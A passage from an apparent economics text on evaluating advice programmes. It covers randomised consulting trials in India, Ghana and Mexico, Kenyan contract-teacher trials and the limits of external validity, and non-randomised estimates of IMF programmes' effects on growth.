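The Mexican trial gave businesses much more advice than the Ghanaian one, and its businesses were larger than those in Ghana but smaller than those in India. *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* (Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar, 2018) describes 432 firms in the state of Puebla, with 14 employees on average, that applied for subsidised consulting. The trial randomly selected 150 of them to receive it. Each worked with one of nine local consulting firms for four hours a week over a year, which would have cost about $11,900 at market prices. The smallest firms paid 10 per cent of that and the largest about 30 per cent.

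The owner and the consultant chose what to work on after a day of diagnosis, rather than following a fixed list of practices. Their choices ranged from accounting software to settling family quarrels. When the researchers asked about 11 management practices a year later, only marketing and formal accounts had clearly improved.

A survey after one year found that productivity and return on assets had risen by about a fifth of a standard deviation and profits by about a tenth. But the results for profits and return on assets depended on the statistical method and on how the researchers handled extreme values. Sales, assets and the number of workers did not change significantly.

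The researchers later obtained social security records for the five years after the programme. Over that period, the firms offered consulting had 57 per cent more employees than they would otherwise have had, and their total wage bill was 72 per cent higher. The gap in employment widened every year except the fifth.

The social security records are more trustworthy than a survey because the owners were not reporting to the people who had helped them. The size of the effect is less certain, since the confidence intervals exclude zero but include much smaller gains. Many of the firms were so small that a single hire was a large percentage increase. The records also cover only registered workers, so part of the rise could come from firms registering people they already employed.

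### Where a single question misleads

The table sets out what the three trials found on each of the four questions.

| | India | Ghana | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the advice sound? | Standard factory practice in richer countries | Standard advice for small businesses | Differed from firm to firm |
| Did owners follow it? | Use of practices up 38 points, against 12 in control plants | Yes, at first | Clear change in 2 of 11 practices |
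| Did it help? | Productivity up 16.6% in a year | No rise in profits | Productivity up after a year; 57% more employees over five years |
| Did the change last? | 60% of the gain in practices remained in 2017 | No | Gap in employment grew for four years; later practices unknown |

If a panel of experts had been asked only whether the advice in Ghana was sound, they would have approved it. There was some evidence for it, since tailors with better business practices earned higher profits at the start of the trial (a correlation of 0.26). But the trial gives good reason to suspect that this correlation reflects selection bias, with more capable tailors both keeping better records and earning more.

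Measuring only whether people follow advice would also have made the Ghanaian programme look like a success while the consultants were visiting. An evaluator who measured only results could make the opposite mistake, judging good advice to be bad because a firm ignored it and its profits didn't improve. Bruhn and colleagues point out that their trial tested two things at once, whether better management helps small firms and whether consultants can teach it. If the firms had not improved, the trial would not have shown whether better management didn't help or the consultants had failed to teach it.

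In Mexico the timing mattered most. The programme was supposed to create jobs, and after one year there was no sign that it had. An official who judged it then would have missed the gain in employment that later appeared. (The state did end the programme after one year instead of the planned two, but for lack of money and before any results were out.)

It is harder to say whether dropping advice is a bad sign. Indian plants gave up many of the new practices but seem to have kept their productivity advantage. If the Ghanaian tailors had found that record-keeping didn't raise their profits, continuing it would have wasted their time. An evaluator therefore needs to know what a practice achieved before counting its disappearance as a failure.

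The trials can't show why consulting worked in India and Mexico but not in Ghana, because they differed in several ways that could matter. The Ghanaian businesses were the smallest and got the least advice, about 10 hours compared with roughly 200 in Mexico and 75 days in India. The Mexican owners also applied for help and paid part of the cost, while the researchers in Ghana picked tailors from a list.

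### Was it the advice or the attention?

Besides giving advice, consultants visit every week, ask how things are going and collect figures, and owners may take more care because someone is watching. An owner may also act on a suggestion because it comes from a famous firm, even if a junior manager has been making it for years. A trial that compares consulting with no consulting therefore measures the combined effect of all these things, and the content of the advice might account for little of it.

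In India, use of the 38 practices rose by about 26 percentage points more in the treatment plants than in the control plants. Dividing the 16.6 per cent gain in productivity by 0.26 suggests that going from none of the practices to all 38 would raise productivity by 64 per cent. This estimate depends on assuming that the consultants affected productivity only through those practices, and that the gain from a 26-point increase scales proportionally to 100 points.

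The Indian trial partly answers the objection that the consultants' attention, rather than their advice, produced the gains. Control plants had the same consultants, diagnosis and later data collection, so none of these alone can explain the difference. But control plants received only 15 days of intensive attention, compared with 75 for treatment plants. There is stronger evidence that the advice itself mattered: defects fell where consultants had worked on defects, and directors copied the practices to plants that no consultant had helped. The gap in practices also lasted for years after the consultants left, which a temporary effect of being watched would not explain.

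In Ghana, a year of visits from a well-known firm did not raise profits, which is some evidence against attention and prestige as a full explanation. The results from Mexico are harder to interpret. An index of the owners' confidence and goal-setting rose, and six of eight firms in the researchers' case studies had worked on a mission statement, so a weekly appointment with anyone who asked about goals might have had the same effect. Because each firm got different advice, Bruhn and colleagues can't estimate the return to any particular practice.

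Different control groups would separate the parts of the bundle.

| What the control group gets | What the comparison with full consulting measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole bundle |
| The diagnosis and recommendations only, as in India | Months of help and attention in carrying them out |
| The same hours with the same consultants, but no recommendations | The content of the advice |
| The same advice and help from a little-known firm | The prestige of the adviser |

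The design in the third row would address the objection most directly, but it would be hard to run well. Consultants would know they were giving the version without advice and might put less effort into it. Good questions can also be a form of advice, since an owner who has to explain the accounts every week may start keeping better ones. A more practical design would give every plant real help for the same number of days, half of them with quality and half with staffing. If defects fell much more in the plants that got help with quality, the content of the advice must have mattered.

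Either design needs a larger trial, because the difference between the groups will be smaller when both see consultants. If content accounts for half of the total effect, detecting its share takes about four times as many firms as detecting the total.

A government that plans to buy the same consulting for more firms may not need to know which part of it works. The question becomes important when a manual or an AI business adviser would replace the consultants. It is much harder to answer when the advice comes with a loan, as in International Monetary Fund (IMF) programmes.

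## Contract teachers in Kenya: whether a result holds elsewhere

The consulting trials in India, Ghana and Mexico gave different results, but the trials differed in too many ways for anyone to say why. Two trials in Kenyan primary schools come closer to an explanation. In the first, children learned more when a charity paid for an extra teacher on a short contract. In the second, researchers tried the same idea across the country and drew lots to decide whether a charity or the government would run it. In their preferred analysis, only the charity's teachers raised test scores.

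External validity concerns whether a result holds for other people, places, times or providers. Critics have long said that randomised trials are weakest here, and the Kenyan case is a good test of their arguments.

### The first trial

Kenya abolished primary-school fees in 2003. Enrolment rose by nearly 30 per cent, while parents' committees lost the fee income they had used to hire extra teachers. By 2005 the average first-grade class in western Kenya had about 83 pupils.

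*School governance, teacher incentives, and pupil–teacher ratios* (Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, 2015) describes a programme that gave 70 randomly chosen schools money for one extra first-grade teacher. Another 70 schools served as controls. The new teachers had the same qualifications as civil-service teachers but earned about $35 a month, a quarter of the usual salary. The school committee could replace them after a year, whereas civil-service teachers almost never lost their jobs.

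Pupils were also assigned at random either to the new teacher's class or to stay with the civil-service teachers. Of the 70 committees, 34 randomly chosen ones received 90 minutes of training in how to interview applicants and check attendance. The table shows test scores after 15 months of teaching and how often researchers making surprise visits found teachers at work in a classroom.

| | Effect on test scores, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Teachers found teaching |
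|---|---|---|
| Control schools | | 58% |
| Civil-service class, committee not trained | +0.04 (−0.16 to 0.24) | 42% |
| Contract teacher's class, committee not trained | +0.24 (0.03 to 0.45) | 70% |
| Civil-service class, committee trained | +0.18 (−0.04 to 0.39) | 50% |
| Contract teacher's class, committee trained | +0.22 (0.03 to 0.41) | 79% |

A gain of 0.24 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the control group to about the 60th percentile. Pupils who stayed with civil-service teachers in schools without committee training gained almost nothing, although the average class had shrunk from 82 to 44. One likely reason is that their teachers taught less once a colleague could cover for them. Civil-service teachers also got about a third of the new jobs for their relatives, and the relatives' pupils seem to have learned less.

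The training may have reduced both problems, but the difference between +0.04 and +0.18 could easily be due to chance. A year after the programme ended, with the pupils back in large ordinary classes, Duflo and colleagues could no longer detect clear gains.

They think the contract teachers worked hard partly because they hoped for a permanent post. By the start of the following year, 47 per cent had one, and teachers whose pupils scored well were more likely to get one. So the trial tested a short contract with a good chance of a permanent post for those who performed well, rather than a short contract alone.

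### The government hires 18,000 teachers

In 2009 Kenya's government announced that it would pay for contract teachers nationwide, and researchers designed a pilot to guide the expansion. The pilot began in June 2010. By October the ministry had given in to political pressure and hired 18,000 contract teachers, nearly one for every primary school in the country.

The national scheme had little in common with the original programme. It paid teachers much more, and it selected them under civil-service rules that gave most weight to the year an applicant had graduated, instead of letting school committees choose. The teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 teachers permanent. Duflo and colleagues point out that nothing in the first trial's results supported a scheme that promised everyone a permanent job.

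### The same contract from two employers

The pilot continued alongside the expansion. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) studied 192 crowded schools across all eight provinces. They sorted the schools into similar groups of three. In each group, a draw assigned one school to get no extra teacher, one to get a teacher through the government and one to get a teacher through World Vision, an international charity. The teachers' contracts were identical. After 17 months, the researchers tested pupils in mathematics and English.

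| Effect on test scores, in standard deviations | Charity | Government | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +0.15 | +0.12 | 0.03 (−0.20 to 0.26) |
| Adjusted for schools' scores before the programme | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.16 (−0.02 to 0.35) |
| Based on the change in each school's scores | +0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.38) |

The adjustments matter because the government's schools happened to start with higher scores. Their pupils were 0.14 standard deviations ahead of the control group before the contract teachers arrived, so finishing 0.12 ahead was no improvement.

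The charity's result shows that contract teachers can be effective outside western Kenya. After roughly correcting for how long pupils spent with the new teacher, Bold and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.25 standard deviations a year, compared with 0.19 in the first trial. A trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had also found gains. The change of employer seems to have mattered more than the change of place.

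### Why the government's teachers did no better

Bold and colleagues interviewed the contract teachers afterwards and compared the two groups.

| | Government | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay in paying salaries | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |
| School received a monitoring visit | 85% | 96% |
| Teacher present on the day of a visit | 63% | 73% |
| Teacher was a friend or relative of school staff or committee members | 67% | 37% |
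| Teacher felt the union represented their interests | 38% | 15% |

Late pay seems to explain the gap better than favouritism does. Pupils taught by friends and relatives gained no less than other pupils, but each extra month of delay in pay was associated with a gain about 0.06 standard deviations smaller. The extra month of delay in government schools would therefore account for about a third of the gap.

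The researchers give most weight to the dispute over the 18,000 jobs. A short contract motivates a teacher only if she believes the school might not renew it. The union's campaign did not cover the teachers in the pilot, but those working for the government had more reason to think they would benefit from any deal. Pupils' gains in government schools were 0.29 standard deviations lower where the teacher or school had had contact with the union, and 0.26 lower where one of the 18,000 teachers also worked. Neither pattern appeared in the charity's schools. Similar shares of both groups of teachers eventually got permanent posts (42 and 47 per cent), so they differed mainly in what they expected.

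Bold and colleagues attribute about half the gap to this political backlash. That explanation is plausible, but the figure is a rough guess, because the lottery decided who employed each teacher but not who met the union or whose pay came late. A badly run district might pay teachers late and also have poor teaching for other reasons, which is selection bias again. Both union estimates are also imprecise enough that they could reasonably be due to chance.

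The government might still be able to run such a programme. The pilot also randomly varied pay, hiring and committee training. Government schools that combined higher pay, central hiring and a trained committee scored 0.53 standard deviations above the control group. The same package without the training, the closest match to the national scheme, gave an estimate of −0.25. But each figure comes from only four schools, and the researchers compared 16 combinations, so some were bound to look very good or very bad by chance.

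### Balance in a single trial

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright object to the belief that randomisation makes two groups alike. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, write the result of a trial as a sum, which in words is:

difference between the groups = average effect + net imbalance in everything else that matters

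The last term averages to zero over many draws but can be any size in a single trial. Yet a manual from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank says that random assignment has "eliminated all observed and unobserved factors" that might explain a difference.

Random assignment can still leave groups unequal by chance, as happened in the second Kenyan trial. The researchers drew coloured balls from bags, but the government's schools ended up with a head start about as large as the effect the trial was meant to measure. Without an adjustment for that head start, the two employers look almost equally good, so the trial's best-known finding depends on the adjustment.

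Adjusting for earlier scores is sensible, because the early tests took place before the draw and Bold and colleagues checked for tampering and faulty marking and found little cause for concern. But the abstract's claim that the government's teachers had "zero impact" is too strong. After the adjustment, the interval for their effect runs from −0.16 to 0.20, which includes the charity's 0.18.

The margin of error around the unadjusted gap of 0.03 extended up to 0.26, though, so a careful reader would not have taken the result as proof that the employers were equally good. Deaton and Cartwright accept that the real virtue of randomisation is that it lets researchers calculate how far luck might have misled them. They recommend using prior knowledge to reduce the role of luck, for example by matching similar units before randomly assigning them. Bold and colleagues did match their schools, but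 the early test data were incomplete, and they had to fill gaps with district averages.

Guido Imbens, the econometrician who revisited LaLonde's data with Yiqing Xu, has defended trials against Deaton's criticisms since *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2010). He argues that policy debates should consider studies that give a credible answer for a limited group, and that studies that can't separate cause from selection are of little use. His argument is persuasive on the question of balance, because non-randomised comparisons have imbalances too, and their margins of error don't account for them.

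Abhijit Banerjee and several co-authors give another reason to randomise, which Deaton and Cartwright discuss. A researcher who already knows a lot could learn more by choosing the groups deliberately, but sceptics would not trust the choice. In Kenya, the ministry, the union and the charity all had a stake in the answer, and choosing the groups by random draw allowed a comparison that none of them had arranged.

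### Theory and prior knowledge

Deaton and Cartwright's other main argument is that the result of a randomised controlled trial (RCT) doesn't by itself show that a programme will work elsewhere. Someone has to explain why the programme worked and then check whether the same reasons apply in the new place. "We are not against RCTs, only magical thinking about them," they write.

This criticism fits the Kenyan case best. Anyone who took the first trial to show that "contract teachers raise scores" had no reason to worry about the national scheme. But if teachers had worked hard because their future depended on it, guaranteed jobs were an obvious threat to the result. There was also good reason to doubt that the ministry could supervise teachers, because Kenya's anti-corruption commission had estimated that the government's payroll included 32,000 "ghost teachers", 14 per cent of the total.

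But the explanation also relied on evidence from the first trial. Surprise visits showed that contract teachers taught more and their colleagues taught less, and a separate lottery for pupils showed that smaller classes alone did little. Trials that collect this kind of evidence are much more useful elsewhere than trials that report only a final score. Even with a good theory, the government would have had to guess how large the loss would be.

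### Local records or a distant trial

Officials often have non-randomised records from their own country and a randomised trial from somewhere else. Pritchett and Sandefur (2013), in *Context Matters for Size*, argue that the local records may be the better guide. (Sandefur is also a co-author of the second Kenyan trial.) In simplified form, the expected squared errors are:

local records: (sampling error)² + (selection bias)²

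distant trial: (sampling error)² + (difference between the two places' true effects)²

Suppose that both studies have a sampling error of 0.05 standard deviations, the local records have a bias of 0.10, and the true effects in the two places differ by 0.30. The typical error is then about 0.11 for the local records and 0.30 for the trial. If the local bias were 0.40 instead, the typical error for the local records would be about 0.40, and the trial would be more accurate.

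True effects in education seem to vary widely. Private-school vouchers awarded by lottery in Colombia raised scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, while the best available evidence suggests that Chile's nationwide vouchers did not raise them. Pritchett and Sandefur (2015), in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, extended the comparison to microcredit and migration, and again found that estimates from local records had smaller errors on average than estimates from trials elsewhere.

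But officials can't see the bias in their own records, and LaLonde's study of job training found that such bias was often large. A different doubt, raised in a World Bank blog post, is whether anyone really makes policy by importing the only available trial from a distant country and ignoring everything known locally.

The local-records rule would probably not have helped Kenya's government. The first trial was already local in that it took place in Kenya. Many Kenyan schools also had contract teachers paid by parents, and an official could have compared their pupils with those of civil-service teachers. But because parents employed these teachers, the comparison would have missed the same problem as the trial, and it would also have had selection bias. Pritchett and Sandefur do count a change from a charity to a ministry as a change of context. Their advice to run far more trials inside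 the organisations that will do the work would have helped.

### Small questions and trials at scale

Another complaint, which Lant Pritchett has made for years, is that trials study whatever researchers can randomise, which is rarely what matters most. Researchers can allocate teachers or tablets by lottery, but not a country's trade policy. Yet economic growth has done far more than any aid project to reduce poverty in countries such as China and Vietnam. In *Good Economics for Hard Times* (2019), Banerjee and Duflo reply that economists don't know how to make a poor country grow faster, but know quite a lot about improving schools and health.

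Both views can be right, since it is worth finding out how to teach children to read however important growth is. But the Kenyan case shows that the objection applies even within education. The fight over 18,000 jobs was a national event, so a lottery among schools could not show what would have happened without it. Bold and colleagues could only compare teachers who were more exposed to it with those who were less exposed.

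Karthik Muralidharan and Paul Niehaus accept much of this criticism in *Experimentation at Scale* (2017) and propose bigger trials in response. They want researchers to draw samples from the whole population a policy will serve, treat many people at once, and randomise large areas to measure effects on wages, prices and neighbours. With Sandip Sukhtankar, they had randomised the introduction of a new payment system for welfare programmes across 158 subdistricts of Andhra Pradesh with a combined population of 19 million. They later found that poor households' earnings rose by about 14 per cent, mostly because private employers paid and hired more. As with deworming, a trial that randomised individual households would have missed much of this spillover.

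By this standard, the second Kenyan trial was only partly large-scale. It covered all eight provinces and used the real ministry, but it randomised individual schools rather than larger groups of them.

*Mainstreaming an Effective Intervention* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2016) shows how repeated trials can turn a charity's programme into a government one. Working outside school, volunteers from the Indian charity Pratham had improved children's reading by grouping them by what they could already do instead of by age. Government teachers in Bihar and Uttarakhand were trained in the method but did not adopt it. The researchers concluded that teachers needed protected time and support from their own supervisors. In Haryana the researchers arranged both, and language scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations. In Uttar Pradesh, where Pratham's own teams ran intensive camps inside schools,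 the gain was 0.70 standard deviations.

This answers the criticism that trials can only show that a programme failed to scale. It also suggests that charities keep an advantage, although the two states used different versions of the programme. In *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, Deaton grants that supporters and critics of trials have learned from each other, "at least to an extent".

### How much results vary from place to place

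The IGC, a research centre on growth in developing countries, points out that when an experiment has been repeated enough times, researchers can measure external validity by testing how well the results of some trials predict the results of others.

In *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020), Eva Vivalt compared results across hundreds of studies of 20 kinds of development programme. For the median combination of programme and outcome, one study's result had about a 61 per cent chance of correctly predicting whether another's would be positive or negative, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Predictions based on the average effect in similar studies were typically wrong by about two and a half times that average. As in Kenya, programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even after she allowed for the size of the study.

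These figures look worse partly because many effects are close to zero, where a small difference changes the sign. Some of the differences between published results are also due to sampling error, and estimating how much requires a method that separates it from real variation.

One such method is partial pooling. Suppose three towns have each run a trial of small business loans, and the true effects on monthly profit vary between towns with a standard deviation of $10 (all figures are invented). The method replaces each town's estimate with a weighted average of that estimate and the overall mean, much as GiveWell combined the deworming result with its own expectation. A formula sets the weight w on the town's own estimate:

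w = variance between towns / (variance between towns + town's sampling variance)

The overall mean here is $10. It gives more weight to the more precise trials, but not as much as it would if the true effect were the same in every town.

| Town | Own estimate | Standard error | w | Estimate after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | $20 | 0.2 | $16 |
| B | $22 | $10 | 0.5 | $16 |
| C | −$5 | $5 | 0.8 | −$2 |

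Town A's striking result shrinks most because its trial was so imprecise. Town C's estimate stays close to its own trial result. Complete pooling, which assumes the loans had the same effect everywhere, would give about $2 for every town and ignore good evidence that C differs from the others. For a fourth town with no trial, the best prediction is $10, with a 95 per cent range from about −$15 to $35. That range matters more to an official there than any single trial. In real studies the variation between towns is unknown, so researchers have to estimate it from the same trials, and three trials would give a poor estimate.

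Rachael Meager applied a fuller version of the method to seven randomised trials of microcredit, in Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines. In *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2019), she estimates that about 60 per cent of the apparent variation in effects was sampling error. The average effects on household businesses and consumption were small and possibly zero. Because the effects varied less between countries than the trial results had suggested, a lender in an eighth country could reasonably expect similar effects.

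The effects of microcredit may be unusually similar from place to place because most lenders offer much the same product. It would be risky to assume the same of a programme that depends on how an employer treats its staff. Differences within a country can also matter. In Meager's trials, the loans had larger and more varied effects on households that had a business before they borrowed.

A country's characteristics can matter even more. In *From Local to Global*, Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii used more than 100 repetitions of a natural experiment in which the sexes of a couple's children influence whether the couple has another child and whether the mother works. Information about the country reduced their errors in predicting the effect in a new place more than information about individual families did. Family size is a very different subject from teacher hiring, but the finding suggests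 that adjusting a trial's result only for the participants' age or income may not be enough.

For an AI adviser, a new setting is any change that could affect who uses it, what it tells them or whether they act on it. A tool that helped experienced shopkeepers may not help people starting their first business, who know less about which suggestions to ignore. A new language can lower the quality of the answers, and switching from typed messages to voice calls can change what people ask and how much they remember. Earlier results may also not hold for a new version of the model. The Kenyan trials suggest taking a change of provider just as seriously, even if the software is identical, because users may be franker with a charity than with a bank that decides on their loans or a government office that also collects their taxes. If several organisations plan to offer the adviser, a trial could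 randomly assign users among them, as Bold and colleagues did with schools, and measure how much the results depend on the provider before anyone expands the service.

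## IMF programmes: estimating the effect of advice nobody randomised

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that are short of foreign currency and advises their governments on how to run the economy. Since 1944 it has run about 1,300 lending programmes in more than 150 countries (Balima and Sokolova, 2020, *IMF Programs and Economic Growth*). None was assigned at random, so economists have spent four decades estimating the programmes' effects from records. They still disagree about whether the programmes raise or lower growth.

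An IMF programme usually has four parts. The first is a loan paid in instalments. The second is a set of conditions the government has to meet to keep receiving the loan, such as a ceiling on its borrowing or a new banking law. *Are IMF Rescue Packages Effective?* (Kuruc, 2021) reports an average of 33 conditions at the start of an emergency loan. The third is advice from IMF economists that goes beyond the conditions. The fourth is the IMF's approval, which may persuade donors and private investors to provide money. A country's growth rate reflects all four, so we can learn little about whether the advice was good from studying ordinary programmes.

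### Why borrowers are hard to compare

Governments mostly turn to the IMF when something has gone wrong. Kuruc looked at growth around emergency loans between 1970 and 2013 and found that it fell, hit bottom around the time of the loan and then rebounded. But growth follows the same V-shaped path around banking, currency and debt crises in general, with or without the IMF. This is the national equivalent of Ashenfelter's dip, the slump in earnings before job training. Borrowers were already in trouble and would have partly recovered anyway, so comparing them with other countries makes the IMF look harmful, and comparing them with their own worst year makes it look helpful.

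Bas and Stone (2013), in *Adverse selection and growth under IMF programs*, describe a less visible problem, which they compare to the market for used cars. Sellers know more about their cars than buyers do, so too many of the cars for sale are bad. Governments likewise know things about their finances and intentions that the IMF doesn't. In 1994 Mexico delayed telling the IMF how low its reserves were, and in 1996 Russia's central bank secretly spent reserves it had placed offshore. A government that doesn't plan to reform loses little by promising to, while well-run countries tend to avoid the IMF. If this is right, borrowers would have grown more slowly than other countries with the same published figures even without a programme, and adjusting for those figures won't remove the bias.

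The IMF's own choices may bias estimates in the opposite direction. It is supposed to lend only to countries that can repay, so it may pick those about to recover.

### How the estimated effect changed sign

In 2000 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and James Vreeland pointed out that the government has to want a programme and the IMF has to agree to it, but when there is no programme the records don't show which of them refused. Przeworski and Vreeland estimated both decisions and used the results to correct for selection, much as Heckman's method does for job training. They found that programmes lowered growth while in effect.

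Barro and Lee (2005), in *IMF Programs*, used countries' political and economic ties to the IMF's main shareholders as a possible substitute for random assignment. Countries with close ties, such as those that vote with the United States at the United Nations, get larger and more frequent loans. If the ties have nothing else to do with growth, the differences in lending they cause are unrelated to how well a country would otherwise do. In the 2002 version of the paper, Barro and Lee found that lending had no clear effect on growth in the same five-year period and a negative effect in the next.

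The assumption is doubtful, because countries friendly with the United States may also get more aid and trade. Even if it holds, the result applies only to lending that depended on such ties. If the IMF is more lenient with countries friendly with its shareholders, governments may reform least under these programmes.

In *IMF and Economic Growth*, Dreher (2005) tried to separate the effects of the IMF's loans, conditions and advice, using data on 98 countries from 1970 to 2000. The analysis included the size of the loans and a measure of whether governments met the conditions, so any remaining effect of being in a programme should partly reflect the advice. That effect was a loss of 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points of growth a year. Meeting the conditions offset less than 0.1 points of the loss, and the loans had no reliable effect.

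Taken at face value, this means the advice did serious harm. But the estimate would also include the effect of any reckless behaviour by governments that expect a rescue. To correct for selection, Dreher predicted which countries would enter a programme partly from their short-term debt and debt payments. This is valid only if these affect growth solely by bringing in the IMF. Statistical tests found no sign of a direct effect, but it is hard to believe that heavy debts do no other damage.

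Bas and Stone modelled the two decisions as a game in which a government guesses how the IMF will respond, then decides whether to apply. They found that the governments most eager to enter a programme had the worst growth prospects. After correcting for this, they estimated that programmes raised short-run growth by an average of 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

They also got a positive average effect from Vreeland's earlier data, so newer data can't fully explain the difference in sign. The sign depended on the model of who enters a programme. For 1970 to 2008, that model correctly classified only 67 per cent of cases as programme or no programme, while calling every case a programme would have been right 51 per cent of the time.

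For each crisis in which the IMF stepped in, Kuruc built a comparison from similar crises in which it did not, an approach that relied less on modelling the decision to intervene. GDP was about 2.8 per cent higher with the IMF by the third year, but the difference had almost disappeared by the sixth. The IMF probably could not have produced the early gap just by lending to countries that it expected to bounce back, because its past forecasts were little help in predicting which recoveries would be unusually strong.

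This is the most convincing of the positive results because it deals directly with the V shape. But it is not good evidence that the advice helped, since one would expect a temporary boost from the money alone, and programmes with more or stricter conditions did not seem to work better.

### Programmes without a loan

In October 2005 the IMF created the Policy Support Instrument (PSI), a programme without lending for poor countries that did not need a loan but wanted the IMF to help design their policies, check their progress and endorse the results. Seven African countries signed up. *Evaluating the Impact of Non-Financial IMF Programs Using the Synthetic Control Method* (Newiak and Willems, 2017) uses their experience to estimate what the IMF contributes apart from its loans.

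With only seven countries, they could not rely on large-group averages. Instead they built a synthetic control for each one, a weighted mix of other countries that resembled it before the PSI. They drew on a pool of 39 developing countries that, by their account, had no IMF programme between 1992 and 2016, though missing data ruled some of them out. For Mozambique in year t, the formula is:

synthetic Mozambiqueₜ = w₁ × (country 1)ₜ + w₂ × (country 2)ₜ + … + w₃₉ × (country 39)ₜ

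No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. A computer chooses them to make the mix as similar as possible to Mozambique before the PSI. In a simplified version, it minimises this sum over the characteristics k:

Σ vₖ × (Mozambique's value of k − the mix's value of k)²

The characteristics include investment, trade, schooling, the size of farming and industry, and GDP per head in 1995, 2000 and 2005. The number vₖ is larger for characteristics that help predict GDP. The estimated effect in any later year is then the gap:

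effectₜ = actual Mozambiqueₜ − synthetic Mozambiqueₜ

Synthetic Mozambique was 76.8 per cent the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and 23.2 per cent Sudan. Suppose GDP per head in some later year is $250 in the DRC, $1,000 in Sudan and $450 in Mozambique (invented figures). The synthetic value is 0.768 × $250 + 0.232 × $1,000 = $424, so the estimated effect is $450 − $424 = $26.

The table shows the average yearly effects from the start of each PSI to 2015. The last column is a check calculated from the GDP figures that Newiak and Willems report. It shows how much faster each country grew than its synthetic control between 2000 and 2005, before the PSI could have had any real effect.

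| Country | Effect on growth per head (points) | Effect on inflation (points) | Growth lead in 2000–05 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabo Verde | +0.5 | −3.3 | −0.3 |
| Mozambique | +1.7 | −8.3 | +3.4 |
| Nigeria | +3.0 | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| Rwanda | +1.2 | −3.3 | +2.2 |
| Senegal | +0.6 | −2.2 | +0.2 |
| Tanzania | +1.1 | −5.4 | +0.7 |
| Uganda | +1.2 | +4.3 | +1.1 |
| Average | +1.3 | −2.8 | +1.1 |

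Newiak and Willems estimate that the programmes raised annual growth by about 1 percentage point and lowered inflation by about 3 points. They found no clear effect on total investment, but foreign investment rose in most of the countries.

To judge whether gaps like these could be due to chance, they ran a placebo test. They pretended that each country in the pool had adopted a PSI, built a synthetic control for it and measured the gap that followed. If the real gaps are much larger than the placebo gaps, chance is a less likely explanation. The test uses the same logic as relabelling the 17 Indian weaving firms in every possible way.

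The real gaps did tend to be larger, but the test was weak because it is useful only for countries that the method can match well, and there were few. In some cases Newiak and Willems had to use only the five best-matched placebos. With five, the real gap would still be the largest by chance one time in six. Namibia also took off after 2005 without any IMF programme, which shows that a country's own good fortune can look like a programme's effect.

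### Whether the PSI study isolates advice

Newiak and Willems argue that the PSI largely avoids the usual selection problem because the countries weren't in crisis. But it may have the opposite problem, because governments whose policies were already improving had the most to gain from an endorsement and the best chance of getting it. The last column of the table supports this suspicion: six of the seven countries were already pulling ahead of their synthetic controls by 2005. Over the full decade from 1995 the match was much closer, with an average lead of only 0.3 points, about three-quarters of it due to Mozambique. Part of the early lead may therefore be noise, but it is also consistent with these economies having started to improve before the IMF endorsed them.

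The comparison countries are another weak point. The DRC appears in six of the seven synthetic controls and makes up more than two-thirds of four of them. It was at war for much of the period used for matching. It also had its own IMF loan programmes, starting in 2002 and 2009, so it did not belong in the pool. Sudan, the other part of synthetic Mozambique, lost most of its oil when South Sudan became independent in 2011.

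Sharing a comparison country also weakens the argument that seven positive results out of seven can't be luck. If the estimates were independent and the PSI did nothing, all seven would come out positive only once in 128 times. But one bad stretch in the DRC would make six countries look good at once. Newiak and Willems repeated the analysis without each country's most heavily weighted match, and only Cabo Verde's growth effect disappeared. That is reassuring, although the remaining countries were a much poorer match.

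Even if the PSI did raise growth, the advice may not have done so alone, because it came with targets, regular reviews and a public endorsement. Newiak and Willems attribute the effect to advice, monitoring and approval together. The comparison countries also received advice, because the IMF regularly reviews the economies of almost all its members and makes recommendations.

Some countries also received financial help alongside their PSIs. Mozambique, Senegal and Tanzania had IMF loan programmes during part of theirs. Nigeria, which has the largest estimated effect, never drew on an IMF loan in the period, but its PSI opened the way to a deal in October 2005 in which creditor governments wrote off about $18 billion of its debt. Nigeria's PSI also lasted only two of the ten years over which the study measures its effect. Without Nigeria, the average growth effect falls from 1.3 points to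 1.05.

Dreher's attempt to isolate the effect of advice gave a large negative estimate, and this one gives a positive estimate of similar size. Both estimate what remains after removing the effect of the loans, and each remainder includes several things besides advice.

### Mozambique's hidden loans

The PSI study's data end in 2015. In April 2016 Mozambique's government admitted to more than $1 billion of borrowing it had hidden from the IMF. State-owned companies had taken out the loans in 2013 and 2014 with government guarantees. The IMF and other donors suspended their funding, the currency fell, and inflation rose sharply. In early 2017 the government defaulted on a bond payment.

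Leaving Mozambique out lowers the average growth effect only slightly, from 1.33 points to 1.27. The effect on inflation shrinks more, from 2.8 points to 1.9, because Mozambique had the largest fall in inflation of the seven. A study that ended two years later would have included some of the cost of the borrowing and might have found a much smaller benefit in Mozambique.

IMF monitoring also failed to detect the loans for about three years, even though Mozambique's PSI had limited new borrowing at commercial rates and the IMF was there to check such limits. The advice to limit this borrowing looks sound, but the government didn't follow it. The IMF's endorsement may have done harm before the loans were discovered if it reassured lenders who would otherwise have asked more questions. We don't know whether Mozambique would have borrowed less without a PSI, so the scandal doesn't establish that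 the programme's overall effect was negative. It does make it harder to treat the IMF's approval as reliable information about a country's finances.

### Completed and abandoned programmes

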